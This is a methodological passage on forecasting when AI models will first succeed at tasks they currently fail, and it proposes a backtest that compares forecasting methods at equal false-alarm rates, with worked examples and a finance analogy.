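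Ladders are the method most often used for public forecasts about leading models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a related approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models, then chose one that predicts a model's general ability from its release date and its benchmark score from that ability. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. They also forecast scores on hacking and AI research benchmarks. Others can check these forecasts, but they do not address tasks on which every agent scores zero. The row for censored-data models is empty because work on them covers how to estimate a trend from incomplete data, not how early the estimate would have warned of a capability.

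### A backtest at equal false-alarm rates

Researchers could compare the methods fairly by giving them all the same past data and tasks. They would choose cut-off dates, perhaps every six months since 2023, and collect the tasks that every model had failed up to each date. Models have since solved some of these tasks, such as AISI's Zero Energy, but not others, such as those in the Elite tier of FrontierCyber. Each method would use only the results available at the cut-off to estimate the chance of a first success within the next 12 months, and would raise an alarm if that chance exceeded a threshold.

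A false alarm would be an alarm followed by 12 months without a success. The fixed window is needed because a task that is unsolved today may be solved next year, so it can't count as impossible. Tasks with less than 12 months of later results couldn't be scored yet. Removing the relevant data from a model's training set, as in Howe's experiments, could provide cases in which an ability is certain not to appear.

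The researchers would then set each method's threshold so that all produced false alarms at the same rate. Suppose 30 tasks were solved within a year of the cut-off and 30 were not. Partial credit raises alarms for 27 of the solved tasks, a median of nine months early, but also for 15 of the unsolved ones. Fine-tuning detects only 15 of the solved tasks, five months early, with 3 false alarms. If the threshold for partial credit were raised until it also produced only 3 false alarms, it might detect 12 of the solved tasks, four months early, and fine-tuning would be the better method at that rate.

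Finance researchers already score forecasts this way. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) fixes a budget of false alerts per security per year, sets the threshold on one set of data, and applies it unchanged to another. With budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts, one model caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of the target events, with median leads of 5.4 to 6.5 trading days. It actually raised 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64 false alerts, so the thresholds did not keep exactly to their budgets on new data. AI evaluators can expect larger differences between budgeted and actual false alerts, because models and tests change faster than the data in that study.

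Such a test would need at least 29 unsolved tasks to show with 95% confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 10%, even if the method raised no false alarms. That figure assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks in one benchmark often are not, since a single new model may solve several at once. The researchers would therefore need tasks from different fields, and should set some fields aside until the thresholds are fixed.

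They would also have to keep later knowledge out of the forecasts. A checklist written after the first success would favour the route that worked. Likelihood scoring would use information that nobody had at the cut-off if its reference solution came from a newer model, and testing old models with today's tools would overstate what an evaluator could have seen at the time. Each method should also be compared with simple rules, such as predicting that every new benchmark will have its first success after the average delay for earlier ones. A complicated method that could not beat such a rule would not be worth the extra effort.

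Some of the past data no longer exists. Developers have withdrawn older models, and outsiders can't fine-tune most closed models or read their internal signals. For future tests, developers could save copies of their models throughout training and keep complete logs of failed attempts. Evaluators could also start a forward-looking test now by publishing each method's forecasts for tasks that still score zero, with fixed alarm thresholds, and scoring the forecasts a year later.
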